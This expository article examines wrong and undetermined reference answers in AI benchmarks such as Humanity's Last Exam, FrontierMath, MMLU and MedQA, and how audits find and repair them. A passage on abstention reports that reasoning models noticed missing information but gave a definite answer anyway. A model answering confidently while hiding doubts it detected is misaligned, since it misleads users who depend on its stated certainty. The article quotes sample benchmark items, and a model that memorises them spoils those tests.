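Zhai and colleagues revised the wording or the reference answer of many HLE questions and tested models on both versions. On the text-only questions they had revised, the models matched the original reference answer 8% to 20% of the time. Some of these questions had a correct answer and only faulty wording, so the models may have matched wrong answers less often than that. On the other hand, every question had already passed HLE's filter, which would have removed many of the wrong answers that models tend to share.

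The result does not depend much on *m*. Raising *m* from 2% to 20% lowers the share of wrong reference answers from 20.5% to 17.4% when models solve 80% of the valid questions, and from 50.8% to 45.7% when they solve 95%. Even with *m* at 50%, the filter would more than double the original error rate, to 11.6%, when models solve 80% of the valid questions.

The calculation also doesn't require mistakes to be equally common on easy and hard questions. Suppose models solve every easy question and no hard one, a fifth of the submissions are hard, and authors make mistakes on 10% of the hard questions but only 3.75% of the easy ones. The average error rate is still 5%, and 21.4% of the accepted questions have wrong answers, close to the earlier figure. An easy question with a wrong answer is as likely to be accepted as a hard one, and most of the accepted errors in this example come from easy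 questions.

There is still little direct evidence that wrong reference answers are concentrated among the questions models miss. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used 73 multiple-choice questions from three exams. The researchers manually reviewed every question that at most one model answered correctly and found two wrong reference answers, both in a high-school exam. One listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other low-scoring questions were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the model had not seen. Because the researchers reviewed only these low-scoring questions, they could not have found a wrong reference answer that the models also gave.

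The most thorough answer checking is best saved for questions that pass the difficulty filter. In the first example, a specialist has to examine 20 questions before the filter to find one error, but only five after it. For HLE, solving each published question once would take about a fifth of the time needed to solve every question that reached reviewers.

### Incentives and copied errors

FutureHouse blamed HLE's errors on the incentives for contributors. In its view, the need to defeat the models led to "gotcha" questions so contrived that they confused even the writers and reviewers. This could happen even to honest contributors. When several strong models all disagree with an answer, its writer would normally check it again, but on HLE the disagreement meant that the question had passed the first stage and might win a prize.

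In their first audit, HLE's organisers found that a low acceptance rate for the author was one warning sign of an imprecise question, which fits this explanation. Contributors who submit many weak questions give the filter many chances to let a mistake through. But the filter would concentrate honest mistakes even without prize money, and nobody seems to have compared the error rates of questions written with and without a prize, so the evidence cannot separate the effect of the prize from that of the filter.

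Short reviews make it easier for a well-presented mistake to survive. Another question that FutureHouse disputed is about how long a drug can be used after someone opens its ampoule, a small sealed glass container holding one dose, in a sterile environment. This limit is called the beyond-use date. HLE's answer is one hour, and the rationale cites a chapter of the *United States Pharmacopeia*, the official American book of drug standards, and explains why "one hour" differs from "immediately". A reviewer with five minutes would find a precise answer, an authoritative source and a sensible-looking argument.

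FutureHouse read the chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials and that staff must use ampoules immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found that the mistake may have come from a 2019 slide presentation on the California pharmacy board's website, which a reader could easily misread as applying the limit to ampoules.

AI research tools that search the web often give the one-hour answer too, which FutureHouse suspects comes from the same slide. Unlike an author's private slip, a copied error rewards models that find the misleading slide over models that read the standard correctly. Agreement among several search tools would not confirm the reference answer, because they might all have found the same page.

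HLE's organisers did use search tools for a different purpose. They examined each question that a model answered correctly only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. This makes the benchmark's answers harder to look up, but it also removes some of the questions with the clearest published support. The check would not flag a wrong reference answer that appears nowhere online. The removals probably had little effect, since models scored about the same on HLE before and after them.

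Some reference answers are right when written and become wrong later. In March 2025, the number of known moons of Saturn rose from 146 to 274. A 2024 benchmark that asked for the number without giving a date would now mark the current number wrong. Outdated knowledge seems to explain few of HLE's faults so far. Zhai and colleagues separately categorized questions that later theory had invalidated, and this was not the most common wording problem in any of the five subjects they revised. Among faulty answers, the most common problem in every subject was that the answer was incorrect.

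## Questions that the available evidence does not settle

A wrong reference answer to an undetermined item cannot be corrected, because there is no right answer to replace it with. Items can be undetermined in four ways that are easy to confuse, and a good response differs for each.

### Four kinds of missing evidence

A question can omit a condition that the answer depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone, a steroid, per kilogram of body weight. The owner asks how much to give the dog but doesn't give its weight, the only other number needed to calculate the dose.

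A question can also be completely worded but lack a document, image or test result needed to answer it. MedQA, a popular set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, includes one about a 60-year-old man with a rare form of dermatitis that has not responded to corticosteroids. The original question refers to a figure, and *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) points out that the text-only version lacks information essential to the diagnosis.

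Published evidence or advice sometimes conflicts. In 2024, an American expert panel recommended that women start breast cancer screening at 40, while Britain's National Health Service was inviting them from 50. A question about the right starting age therefore has two defensible answers. *FindTheFlaws* describes a similar problem with 319 MedQA questions that two practising clinicians answered. Where both disagreed with the answer key, the researchers could not tell whether the clinicians were mistaken, the key was wrong, or the clinicians had learned a different standard in Britain from the one used in the American exam.

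Finally, the answer may be unknown to everyone. Specialists cannot determine what killed Alexander the Great, because the surviving accounts of his last illness fit typhoid fever, malaria and several other causes, and nobody has his remains to test.

The dog's owner can supply the missing weight, and the exam's publisher can supply the missing figure. The screening question becomes answerable once it names a country's guideline, though the medical dispute continues. Rewording cannot make the question about Alexander's death answerable. A response misidentifies the problem if it asks for more details about his death or tells the dog's owner that nobody knows the dose.

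### How a firm reference answer penalises caution

Suppose whoever wrote the dog question pictured a 20-kilogram dog and entered 100 milligrams as the reference answer. A model that asks for the weight, which is the most careful response, gets no point, and neither does one that silently assumes 10 kilograms and answers 50 milligrams. A model that silently guesses 20 kilograms gets the point, although its answer would give a 10-kilogram dog twice the prescribed dose.

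The same thing happens when the grader is looking for a single diagnosis or age, and the model responds by requesting the missing figure or explaining that two guidelines conflict. These responses may be better than the reference answer, but they don't match it.

A difficulty filter lets through questions that omit a necessary weight, because models that ask for it or assume a different weight than the author did do not give the author's answer.

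### The 689 uncertain items in HLE-Verified

Zhai and colleagues tried to separate such questions from ordinary mistakes when they checked every item in HLE. They confirmed 668 items as published, corrected 1,143, and classed the remaining 689 (27.6%) as uncertain. They considered an item uncertain if settling it would take non-standard assumptions, an authoritative outside reference or knowledge that the reviewers lacked, or if experts still disagreed. Each uncertain item has labels for the source of the uncertainty and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

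Only some of these criteria describe a problem with the question itself. If the reviewers lacked the right expertise or reference work, the question may have a clear answer that they couldn't confirm. Zhai and colleagues also required positive evidence before accepting an item. The number of questions that nobody could settle is therefore probably smaller than the 689 that this one project could not.

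Among the items that Zhai and colleagues did not confirm at the first stage, 36.8% of the reference answers in mathematics and 38.2% in biology and medicine were wrong, and only 3% to 4% in each were uncertain. In physics, engineering and the humanities, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the reference answers for such items were uncertain.

The training of the experts who did the checking is part of the explanation. They had trained in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and the repair stage covered only those subjects. Items from fields with subjective conventions went to the uncertain set. In engineering and the humanities, the reviewers found almost no plainly wrong rationales. This is more likely because the project had few people qualified to identify mistakes in these fields than because authors there made so few.

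Mathematics questions are easier to settle because a reviewer can rework the proof or calculation. The low uncertainty in biology is more surprising, since FutureHouse called about a fifth of HLE's biology and chemistry answers "nuanced". The two projects examined different selections of questions, which may explain the difference, but Zhai and colleagues' reviewers may also have been more willing to reach a verdict.

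A lack of specialists doesn't explain the uncertainty in physics, which was within the project's scope. Among the physics questions whose faulty wording the project repaired, the most common fault (57.1%) was an ambiguous, contradictory or underspecified statement. Physics problems often rely on unstated simplifications and sign conventions, and different choices can give different answers. Yet Yeadon and colleagues reached firm verdicts on HLE physics questions with exact answers. The uncertainty may therefore have more to do with how authors wrote particular questions than with physics itself.

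### Recording expert disagreement

When experts disagree, someone has to decide how to turn their answers into a score, and a relabelling of the MedQA test questions shows how much depends on that decision. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), which introduced Google's Med-Gemini models, reports that 18 American primary care physicians relabelled all 1,273 questions, with at least three judging each one.

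Each physician first answered without seeing the key and could choose several options. The physician also reported whether the question referred to missing information, such as a figure or laboratory result, and whether having it would change the answer. The physician then saw the key and could revise the answer. A revised answer that still left out the key's option counted as a vote that the key was wrong. A revised answer with more than one option counted as a vote that the question was ambiguous.

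The physicians' answers overlapped by about 50% on average before they saw the answer key and about 75% afterwards. The key may have reminded them of something they had forgotten, or they may have deferred to it. Either is plausible because they spent a little over four minutes on each question and nobody had told them to consult reference material. If they deferred, the study undercounts wrong keys.

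The researchers then repeatedly drew random committees of three ratings for each question. When the vote had to be unanimous, 3.8% of questions were rated as lacking information, 2.9% as having a wrong key and 0.7% as ambiguous. Removing the questions with missing information or a wrong key raised Med-Gemini's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8%. When two votes out of three were enough, the researchers discarded up to 20.9% of the questions, but accuracy rose only to 92.9%.

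The effect was small because the model had matched the key on most of the questions that the physicians rejected. Under the unanimous rule, about 85 questions had missing information or a wrong key, assuming that none had both. The change in accuracy implies that Med-Gemini had matched the key on roughly 70 of them. It may have learned the exam's conventions or seen the questions in training. Faulty questions can therefore raise a model's score as well as lower it. On HLE, they should lower scores more than they raise them because of the difficulty filter.

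There are four main ways to score a question on which experts disagree. Suppose three of five physicians choose option A and two choose option B:

| Way of recording the disagreement | Model answers A | Model answers B | Model answers C | Model says that the evidence doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Several accepted answers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distribution over answers | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
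| Exclusion | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

A majority vote produces a single reference answer that any grader can use, and it works well when the minority made a mistake. But it records a 3–2 split the same way as a unanimous verdict. If 60% of all physicians favour A and 40% favour B, a random panel of five will choose B about 32% of the time, so the reference answer depends heavily on who is on the panel.

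Accepting several answers is fairer when each is valid, as with the 32 IslamicTurathBench questions that have a list of acceptable responses. But someone still has to decide which minority views are valid and which are mistakes. Accepting more answers also makes guessing easier. On a four-option question, accepting two options raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%.

A distribution of expert answers keeps more information than a single reference answer. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set of 750 Script Concordance Test questions, which test clinical judgement under uncertainty. Each question presents a case and then a new finding, and asks how the finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the argument for a test or treatment. The five possible answers run from much less likely to much more likely. The experts' most common answer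 earns full credit, and the others earn credit in proportion to how many experts chose them. This scoring suits questions of judgement, but on a factual question it would give partial credit for a common misconception. With a small panel, one expert's vote can also change the credit considerably.

Excluding ambiguous questions avoids penalising a model for an answer that some experts support. *Aloe-Vision* (2026), a project on medical models that can read images, removed any question that at least two experts marked as ambiguous, which eliminated three questions and left 105. Between two and four experts assessed each remaining question, so the rule could require both experts to agree on one question but only two of four on another. Exclusion also discards some of the cases in which a doctor would most like to know whether a model is suitably cautious.

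None of these methods gives a model a point for recognising that the evidence is insufficient. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) proposes one that would, for MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark that asks models to calculate medical values from patients' notes. Where the notes don't support a calculation, the proposal is to keep the question and change the reference answer to "N/A". Models would then get credit for declining to calculate, but this only works if experts agree that something is missing. It wouldn't resolve a dispute about what the evidence means.

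### Items made unanswerable on purpose

Other researchers remove the necessary information themselves, so they know in advance that a model should not give a definite answer. Several medical benchmarks collected by Warner and colleagues work this way. One task in LongHealth asks about a patient whose records are absent from the supplied documents, and adds the option "Cannot be answered". MetaMedQA mixes ordinary exam questions with malformed and fictional ones and lets the model choose "I don't know". *MediQ* (2024) gives the model only a patient's age, gender and main complaint, and expects it to ask for the rest, as a doctor would.

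AbstentionBench is much broader. Kirichenko and colleagues, who work at Meta, combined 17 existing datasets with three that they adapted themselves, for a total of over 35,000 questions. They sorted the reasons for abstaining into six categories:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the model's information may be out of date
- the answer depends on personal opinion
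- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

Conflicting published evidence has no category of its own.

For science, they took GPQA Diamond questions that give background before the final question and deleted the background. The invented question about the liver enzyme would become "By what factor does the patient's total exposure to the first drug rise?" They also kept the complete versions, which would show whether a model abstained from everything.

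The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, as judged by another language model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average, at 71%. Models almost always abstained on one set of questions about unknowable facts, but almost never on MediQ questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed all the patient's details. Model size made little difference, with Llama 3.1 averaging 66% at 8 billion parameters and 68% at 405 billion.

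Training models to reason step by step before answering seemed to make them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models with versions that had been given this training, and abstention scores fell by an average of 24 percentage points. Qwen2.5 32B's score fell from 71% to 43% in its reasoning version, s1.1, while accuracy on answerable questions rose from 75% to 80%. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 66% to 46% in a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, while accuracy rose from 78% to 81%.

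Two pairs of models are not enough to show that reasoning always has this effect. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, averaged 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. On the shortened GPQA questions, o1 abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at the default setting and 60% at high effort, with no consistent trend. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

A question may still be answerable after its background is deleted automatically, because the remaining sentence and the answer options may contain enough information. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected one dataset of web searches because many of its supposedly unanswerable questions could be answered without their context.

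### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have missed the problem, or it may have noticed it and answered anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found doubts in the models' written reasoning that did not appear in their final answers. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured detecting the problem and abstaining separately. They used four parts of AbstentionBench, including its MediQ questions, and mathematics questions with a missing premise.

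They also tested two remedies. One was a prompt telling the model to check for missing information first. The other, called Judge-Then-Solve, was training that made the model state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and stop if it was not. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking were:

| Version | Noticed missing information | Abstained | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
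| Original model | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| With the prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| After Judge-Then-Solve training | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

The original model detected the problem in about half the questions but abstained in only two-fifths of those cases. After training, it abstained almost every time it detected the problem, but it detected the problem no more often than with the prompt alone and still missed it in over a quarter of the questions.

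Both remedies made the model less accurate on complete questions. Training raised abstention on incomplete questions by 51.3 points and lowered accuracy on complete ones by 4.1. If giving an unsupported answer is as bad as losing a correct one, the training is worthwhile only when more than about 7% of the questions are incomplete. The physicians unanimously judged only about 4.5% of MedQA questions to be ambiguous or missing information, so the training would probably do slightly more harm than good there. The balance could easily differ for real patients, who often leave out symptoms or test results and could be injured by an unsupported answer.

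Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested a narrower case in which the question has an answer but the correct option has been removed. They used ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. In the instructions, they set a penalty for wrong answers and told the model to abstain if none of the options was correct.

A model might choose a wrong option because it can't solve the problem. To rule this out, Kim and Jung looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original test. With the correct option removed, GPT-5 still chose a wrong one in 10.2% of its responses to these questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4%. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting, so its result may understate what it can do. The smaller GPT-5-mini did much worse on a set covering many subjects (42.2%) than in mathematics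 (12.8%), although the two sets also differ in the number of options.

Before calculating these figures, Kim and Jung excluded 47 of the original 1,237 questions for label errors and 72 because another option might also be correct. One excluded question asks for the ratio of toucans to parrots in a zoo with 15 toucans and 60 parrots. The labelled answer is 1:04, but the options also include 15:60, which is the same ratio.

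These 119 questions are less than a tenth of the set but account for about 40% of the cases in which GPT-5 seemed to choose an invalid option. Without the clean-up, a model that correctly chose 15:60 would have been marked as failing to abstain.

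## How benchmarks are audited and corrected after release

Some researchers find mistakes in a benchmark once they start using it. Usually, someone flags the suspect questions, specialists review them, and the maintainers repair or remove the faulty ones and then rescore the models.

Flagging suspect items for review saves specialists' time. MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) argues that checking every item in a set this large takes so much work that most maintainers rarely revise their benchmarks. Grading mistakes take even longer to find, because a reviewer has to read the models' responses as well as the question and its reference answer.

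A benchmark question is worth checking when the stronger of two related models fails it and the weaker one passes. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an example in which the task is to find *d*(*d*(11) × *d*(20)), where *d*(*n*) is the number of divisors of *n*. Eleven has two divisors and twenty has six, so the answer is *d*(12), which is 6. The original solution gives 6, but the script that extracted the final answer picked up the 12. Qwen3-32B answered 6 in all 20 attempts and got no points, while the smaller Qwen3-8B answered 12 every time and got full marks.

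Maintainers can regrade existing responses if only the reference answer or the grader was wrong, but they have to rerun the models if a problem's wording changes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one case of each in January 2026. A grader had been rejecting correct answers to one problem, and regrading gave five model configurations a point. Another problem was misstated, so Epoch AI tested the corrected version on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two solved it. Limiting the rerun to those models saved work, but lower-scoring models had no chance to earn the point, which was worth about two percentage points on a set of 48 private problems.

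An audit can inflate a model's score by removing sound questions that the model missed. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and an auditor deletes 100 of those it missed, its score rises from 70% to 78% (700 out of 900).

### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

Zhai and colleagues skipped the flagging step and reviewed all 2,500 HLE items. For each item, outside specialists first judged the question, reference answer and rationale separately. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the reference answer. An internal team then considered both kinds of evidence. It kept an item unchanged only if the question and answer seemed sound and there was no serious risk of ambiguity. 668 items met this standard.

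Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to each item that looked repairable, first to the question, then the solution, then the answer. Models could suggest further repairs. Internal experts chose or combined the proposals, with instructions to change as little as possible and preserve what the question was meant to test. This produced the 1,143 revised items. The other 689 stayed in the uncertain set.

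Some repairs can be checked against outside facts. One chemistry question had no solution because its molecular masses were wrong. With the correct masses, the unknown lipid has a mass of 1,501 daltons, which matches cardiolipin, a well-known component of cell membranes.

Other repairs depend on how one reads the question. One question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose each piece of text and a target model accept or reject it. The chance of acceptance is the target model's probability for that piece divided by the draft model's, capped at 1. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips use different routines for the two roles that produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, because the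 two probabilities are equal in theory. Most readers would probably read the question this way, but an engineer who had measured the rate could defend the original answer.

They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision:

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
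| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or reference answer they revised, although DeepSeek V3.2 gained slightly more than 10 points overall. Revisions to the rationale alone don't affect scores.

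The ratio of the two gains is about 26% for most of the models, so roughly a quarter of the text-only questions must have been changed in a way that could affect scores. Zhai and colleagues revised a much larger share of all HLE items, 46%, which suggests that many of their revisions changed only the rationales.

The models also looked much less overconfident after the repairs. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28%. If the new reference answers are right, much of its apparent overconfidence on these questions came from errors in the benchmark.

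HLE's creators have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

### FrontierMath's undetected errors

Epoch AI's first estimate of FrontierMath's error rate was far too low. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

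The second version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, 147 (42%) in total. This was higher than the share flagged in May, so the later review must have found more errors than it dismissed.

If problems in the 2024 subsample had errors at the same rate as the whole set, the second reviewers found only about one error in eight. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added later, doesn't explain the difference, because 38% of its problems had errors, compared with 43% in the other three tiers.

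Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", and a mathematician who only reads through a long solution can easily miss such an error. Better models probably helped to expose them. In 2024, no model that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of the problems, so a model's disagreement with the reference answer was almost no evidence that the answer was wrong. By 2026, the strongest models could solve most of the problems, so their disagreement had become a useful sign that a reference answer might be wrong.

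According to Epoch AI, all models scored higher on the new version, and their ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. If each of the 147 faults had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored only 58% on the old version. The actual maximum was probably somewhat higher, because some corrections may not have changed the answer.

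OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which could give its models an advantage. This access can't explain the top result in the new ranking, which belongs to Claude Fable 5, a competitor's model.

### Using disagreement to find wrong answers

In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder measured how reliable such a warning is. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 of them, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the reference answer.

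The reference answer was wrong in all 63 cases that could be resolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other. Six more questions remained unresolved.

One of the 69 questions asks how importing an entertainment system made in China affects America's net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). The reference answer was that both fall, but all 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models were right, because GDP also includes consumption, which rises by the same amount that net exports fall.

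Unanimous disagreement was therefore very good evidence of a mistake, but most mistakes didn't produce it. MMLU-Redux, the earlier expert review of part of MMLU, had already corrected 85 of the reference answers in this set. All 12 models agreed on a different answer for only 34 of them. Checking only for unanimous disagreement would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

If unanimity also catches 40% of the mistakes that nobody has found yet, the 63 confirmed errors imply about 158 in total, or 2.9% of the questions. The true number may be higher, because the mistakes MMLU-Redux's reviewers found are probably easier to notice than those they missed.

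### Automated audits

An AI system can also inspect the question and its reference answer directly. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, introduced Auto Benchmark Audit, in which one AI agent collected the files for each task and another looked for faults in the instructions, the software environment and the grading. The auditing agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, had to cite the file behind each finding and suggest a repair.

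Wang and colleagues ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged 25.7% of the tasks for at least one major issue, defined as one that makes the task unsolvable, and another 15.1% for minor issues only. The share with major issues was 13.2% in mathematics, 25.7% in science and 41.5% in medicine. These rates include problems other than wrong reference answers. In science, for example, 69% of the issues were in the instructions.

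They measured the system's precision, the share of its findings that were real, and its recall, the share of known faults that it found. The figures in brackets also count partial matches:

| Comparison | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 21 issues that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers fixed | 58% (71%) | 67% (81%) |
| 24 known issues in BixBench | 50% (71%) | 63% (79%) |
| 12 known issues in ScienceAgentBench | 41% (52%) | 83% (92%) |
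| Manual review of 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks | 73% (91%) | Not measured |

The audit's precision on Terminal-Bench 2 is understated because the maintainers' list of fixes was incomplete, and any real fault missing from the list counted as a false alarm. When Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 further findings by hand, 73% were correct under the strict rule. The maintainers' fixes are the best evidence in the table because the maintainers made them without seeing the audit.

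At 73% precision and 67% recall, about a quarter of the major findings may be false alarms, and the system may miss a third of the real faults. Adjusting the 25.7% for both gives an estimate of 28%, so the two kinds of error roughly cancel out. This estimate is rough because the precision and recall figures come from different benchmarks and each recall figure is based on at most 24 known issues.

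The mathematics figure is probably too low for very hard problems. FrontierMath's reviewers missed most of its errors even with the solutions available, and an AI agent that inspects a problem without solving it could easily miss such errors too.

Coding benchmarks have similar faults, though they usually use tests instead of a reference answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that researchers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after an audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, which describes an independent audit of the whole set, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some SWE-Bench Pro tests required a program to use the original code's class names,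 which the instructions didn't give.

### The circularity objection

Most of these audits use models to help choose which questions to check, and some also use them to help write the new reference answers. Scores may then rise partly because the new reference answers are closer to the answers models already give.

Wrong reference answers can lower a model's published score. In an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions, 100 have wrong reference answers. A model answers 70 of those 100 correctly, gives the same wrong answer as the reference on 10, and gives a different wrong answer on 20. It answers 700 of the other 900 correctly. Its published score is 71%, which counts the 700 correct answers and the 10 wrong ones that match the reference. If all the reference answers were correct, it would score 77%.

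Now suppose that auditors check only the questions on which the model and the reference disagree. Even if they make no mistakes, they never see the 10 questions where both give the same wrong answer, so the model keeps credit for those and scores 78%. Suppose they also see the model's answers, and its persuasive explanations lead them to accept wrong answers on 20 (10%) of the 200 sound questions it missed. Its score then rises to 80%. The score appears to have improved by nine percentage points, but only six are real.

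Zhai and colleagues avoided the selection problem by checking every item. But the internal experts saw the models' answers when deciding which items to keep, and model proposals were part of the evidence for repairs. A sound question that no model could solve may therefore have been less likely to enter the verified set.

All seven models did better on the repaired questions than on the unchanged ones. If a quarter of the text-only questions changed, GPT-5.2 scored roughly 40% on the unchanged ones and 52.5% on the repaired ones, so the repaired questions were easier for it than the rest of HLE. The gap is larger for Grok 4.1 Fast, at about 24% and 43%, and very small for Gemini 3 Pro, at 48% and 49%.

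We would expect this pattern if the new reference answers were closer to the models' answers, but HLE's difficulty filter could also cause it. The filter let in easy questions with wrong reference answers, and models score well on these once the answers are corrected. The unchanged questions also seem to include many from the uncertain set, some of which may have no right answer. The scores alone therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from changing the reference answers to be closer to the models' answers.

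Zhai and colleagues also report that the models' average confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points on questions whose faulty wording had been repaired. The models didn't see the reference answers, so the rise suggests that the wording had become clearer, but it doesn't show that the new answers were correct.

Zhai and colleagues are from Alibaba, including its Qwen team, so a model developer revised a benchmark on which its own models compete. There is no sign that they favoured Qwen3-Max, which gained 8.2 points, less than the seven-model average of 9.0. But higher scores make every developer look better. The most convincing check would be for specialists with no ties to a developer to solve a random sample of the revised questions without seeing the old or new answers.

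This objection applies less to Yue and Vance's results. MMLU-Redux's reviewers had already found 34 of the 63 wrong answers, in questions selected at random rather than by how these 12 models responded. The other 29 come from the later review of questions listed because all the models disagreed with the reference answer.

### Safeguards

Auditors can make circularity less likely by hiding the models' answers from reviewers, asking reviewers to derive their own answers first, and including questions that have not been flagged. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question answering, took all three steps. Its auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 612 multiple-choice questions. The four leading models disagreed on 445 of them, and all 12 tested models missed another 107. The remaining 60 were a random sample of the questions that all 12 had answered correctly.

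The researchers shuffled the questions together and didn't tell the auditor which group a question came from or how any model had answered. The auditor chose its own answer before rating the reference answer. A second reviewer, told to defend the reference answer, then re-examined all 136 flagged questions and upheld 125 of the flags. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points.

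The random questions show whether the auditor objects to everything. Of the 125 upheld flags, 60 were on questions where leading models disagreed, and 59 were on a group of 94 questions that every model had missed and on which at least eight had chosen the same alternative. That leaves six, so the auditor and reviewer rejected at most six of the 60 random questions (10%), compared with 59 of the 94 (63%).

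Even when blinded, a language model reviewer isn't independent of other language models. On 45 of those 59 questions, the reviewer's own answer matched the one that the tested models had agreed on. The models may all have been right, or they may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. The random questions have the same weakness, since an auditor that shares the other models' mistakes will tend to approve a wrong reference answer that all of them gave. The researchers released the flagged questions and both sets of reasons so that clinicians could review them.

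Checking answers against a source reduces this dependence. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) describes an audit of 1,500 reference answers to factual questions that a language model had generated. A model from a different family saw each question, its reference answer and the Wikipedia sentence behind it, and judged whether that sentence alone supported the answer. It found no contradictions, though 12.1% of the sentences didn't fully determine the answer. When a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is 0.2%. This limit applies only to disagreement with the source, and Wikipedia can be wrong. Many expert questions also have no single sentence to check against.

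Another safeguard is to use model signals only to decide which questions specialists should review. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) does this with signals based on the probabilities that models assign to each answer option. It compares the signals with expert labels for 373 MMLU questions, only nine of which the experts had marked as flawed. Nine are too few to measure the method's accuracy well, and the paper recommends the method for prioritizing questions for human review, not for detecting every flaw.

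Gaben and colleagues used their screening of IslamicTurathBench in the same way, before release. The experts corrected 112 of the 462 questions the models flagged, rejecting about three-quarters of the suggestions. They didn't delete any questions, so deletion couldn't have inflated the scores.

Some selection bias could still remain. Low scores from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro triggered one of the flags, and both models were also among the ten systems that Gaben and colleagues later evaluated. If only the other eight were marked wrong on a question, it was therefore less likely to be rechecked. Checking a random sample of the 3,003 unflagged questions would show how much this matters. If experts checked 300 and found no mistakes, the error rate among the unflagged questions would probably be below 1%, though this would require about two-thirds more reviewing.

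## How a free-form answer is graded against a reference

A correct reference answer for a free-form question only helps if the grader can recognise the same answer in different words and still reject wrong ones. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the grader only has to compare letters.

An invented question shows how the main methods differ:

*A 70-kilogram adult has taken an overdose of paracetamol. Under the traditional three-bag regimen, which antidote goes into the first bag, and how much of it?*

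The first bag contains 150 milligrams of acetylcysteine per kilogram of body weight, so the reference answer is "acetylcysteine, 10.5 g". A toxicologist might write "10,500 mg of NAC, infused over an hour". This is the same answer in a different unit, with a standard abbreviation for the drug and a correct remark about timing.

### Comparing text, numbers and formulas

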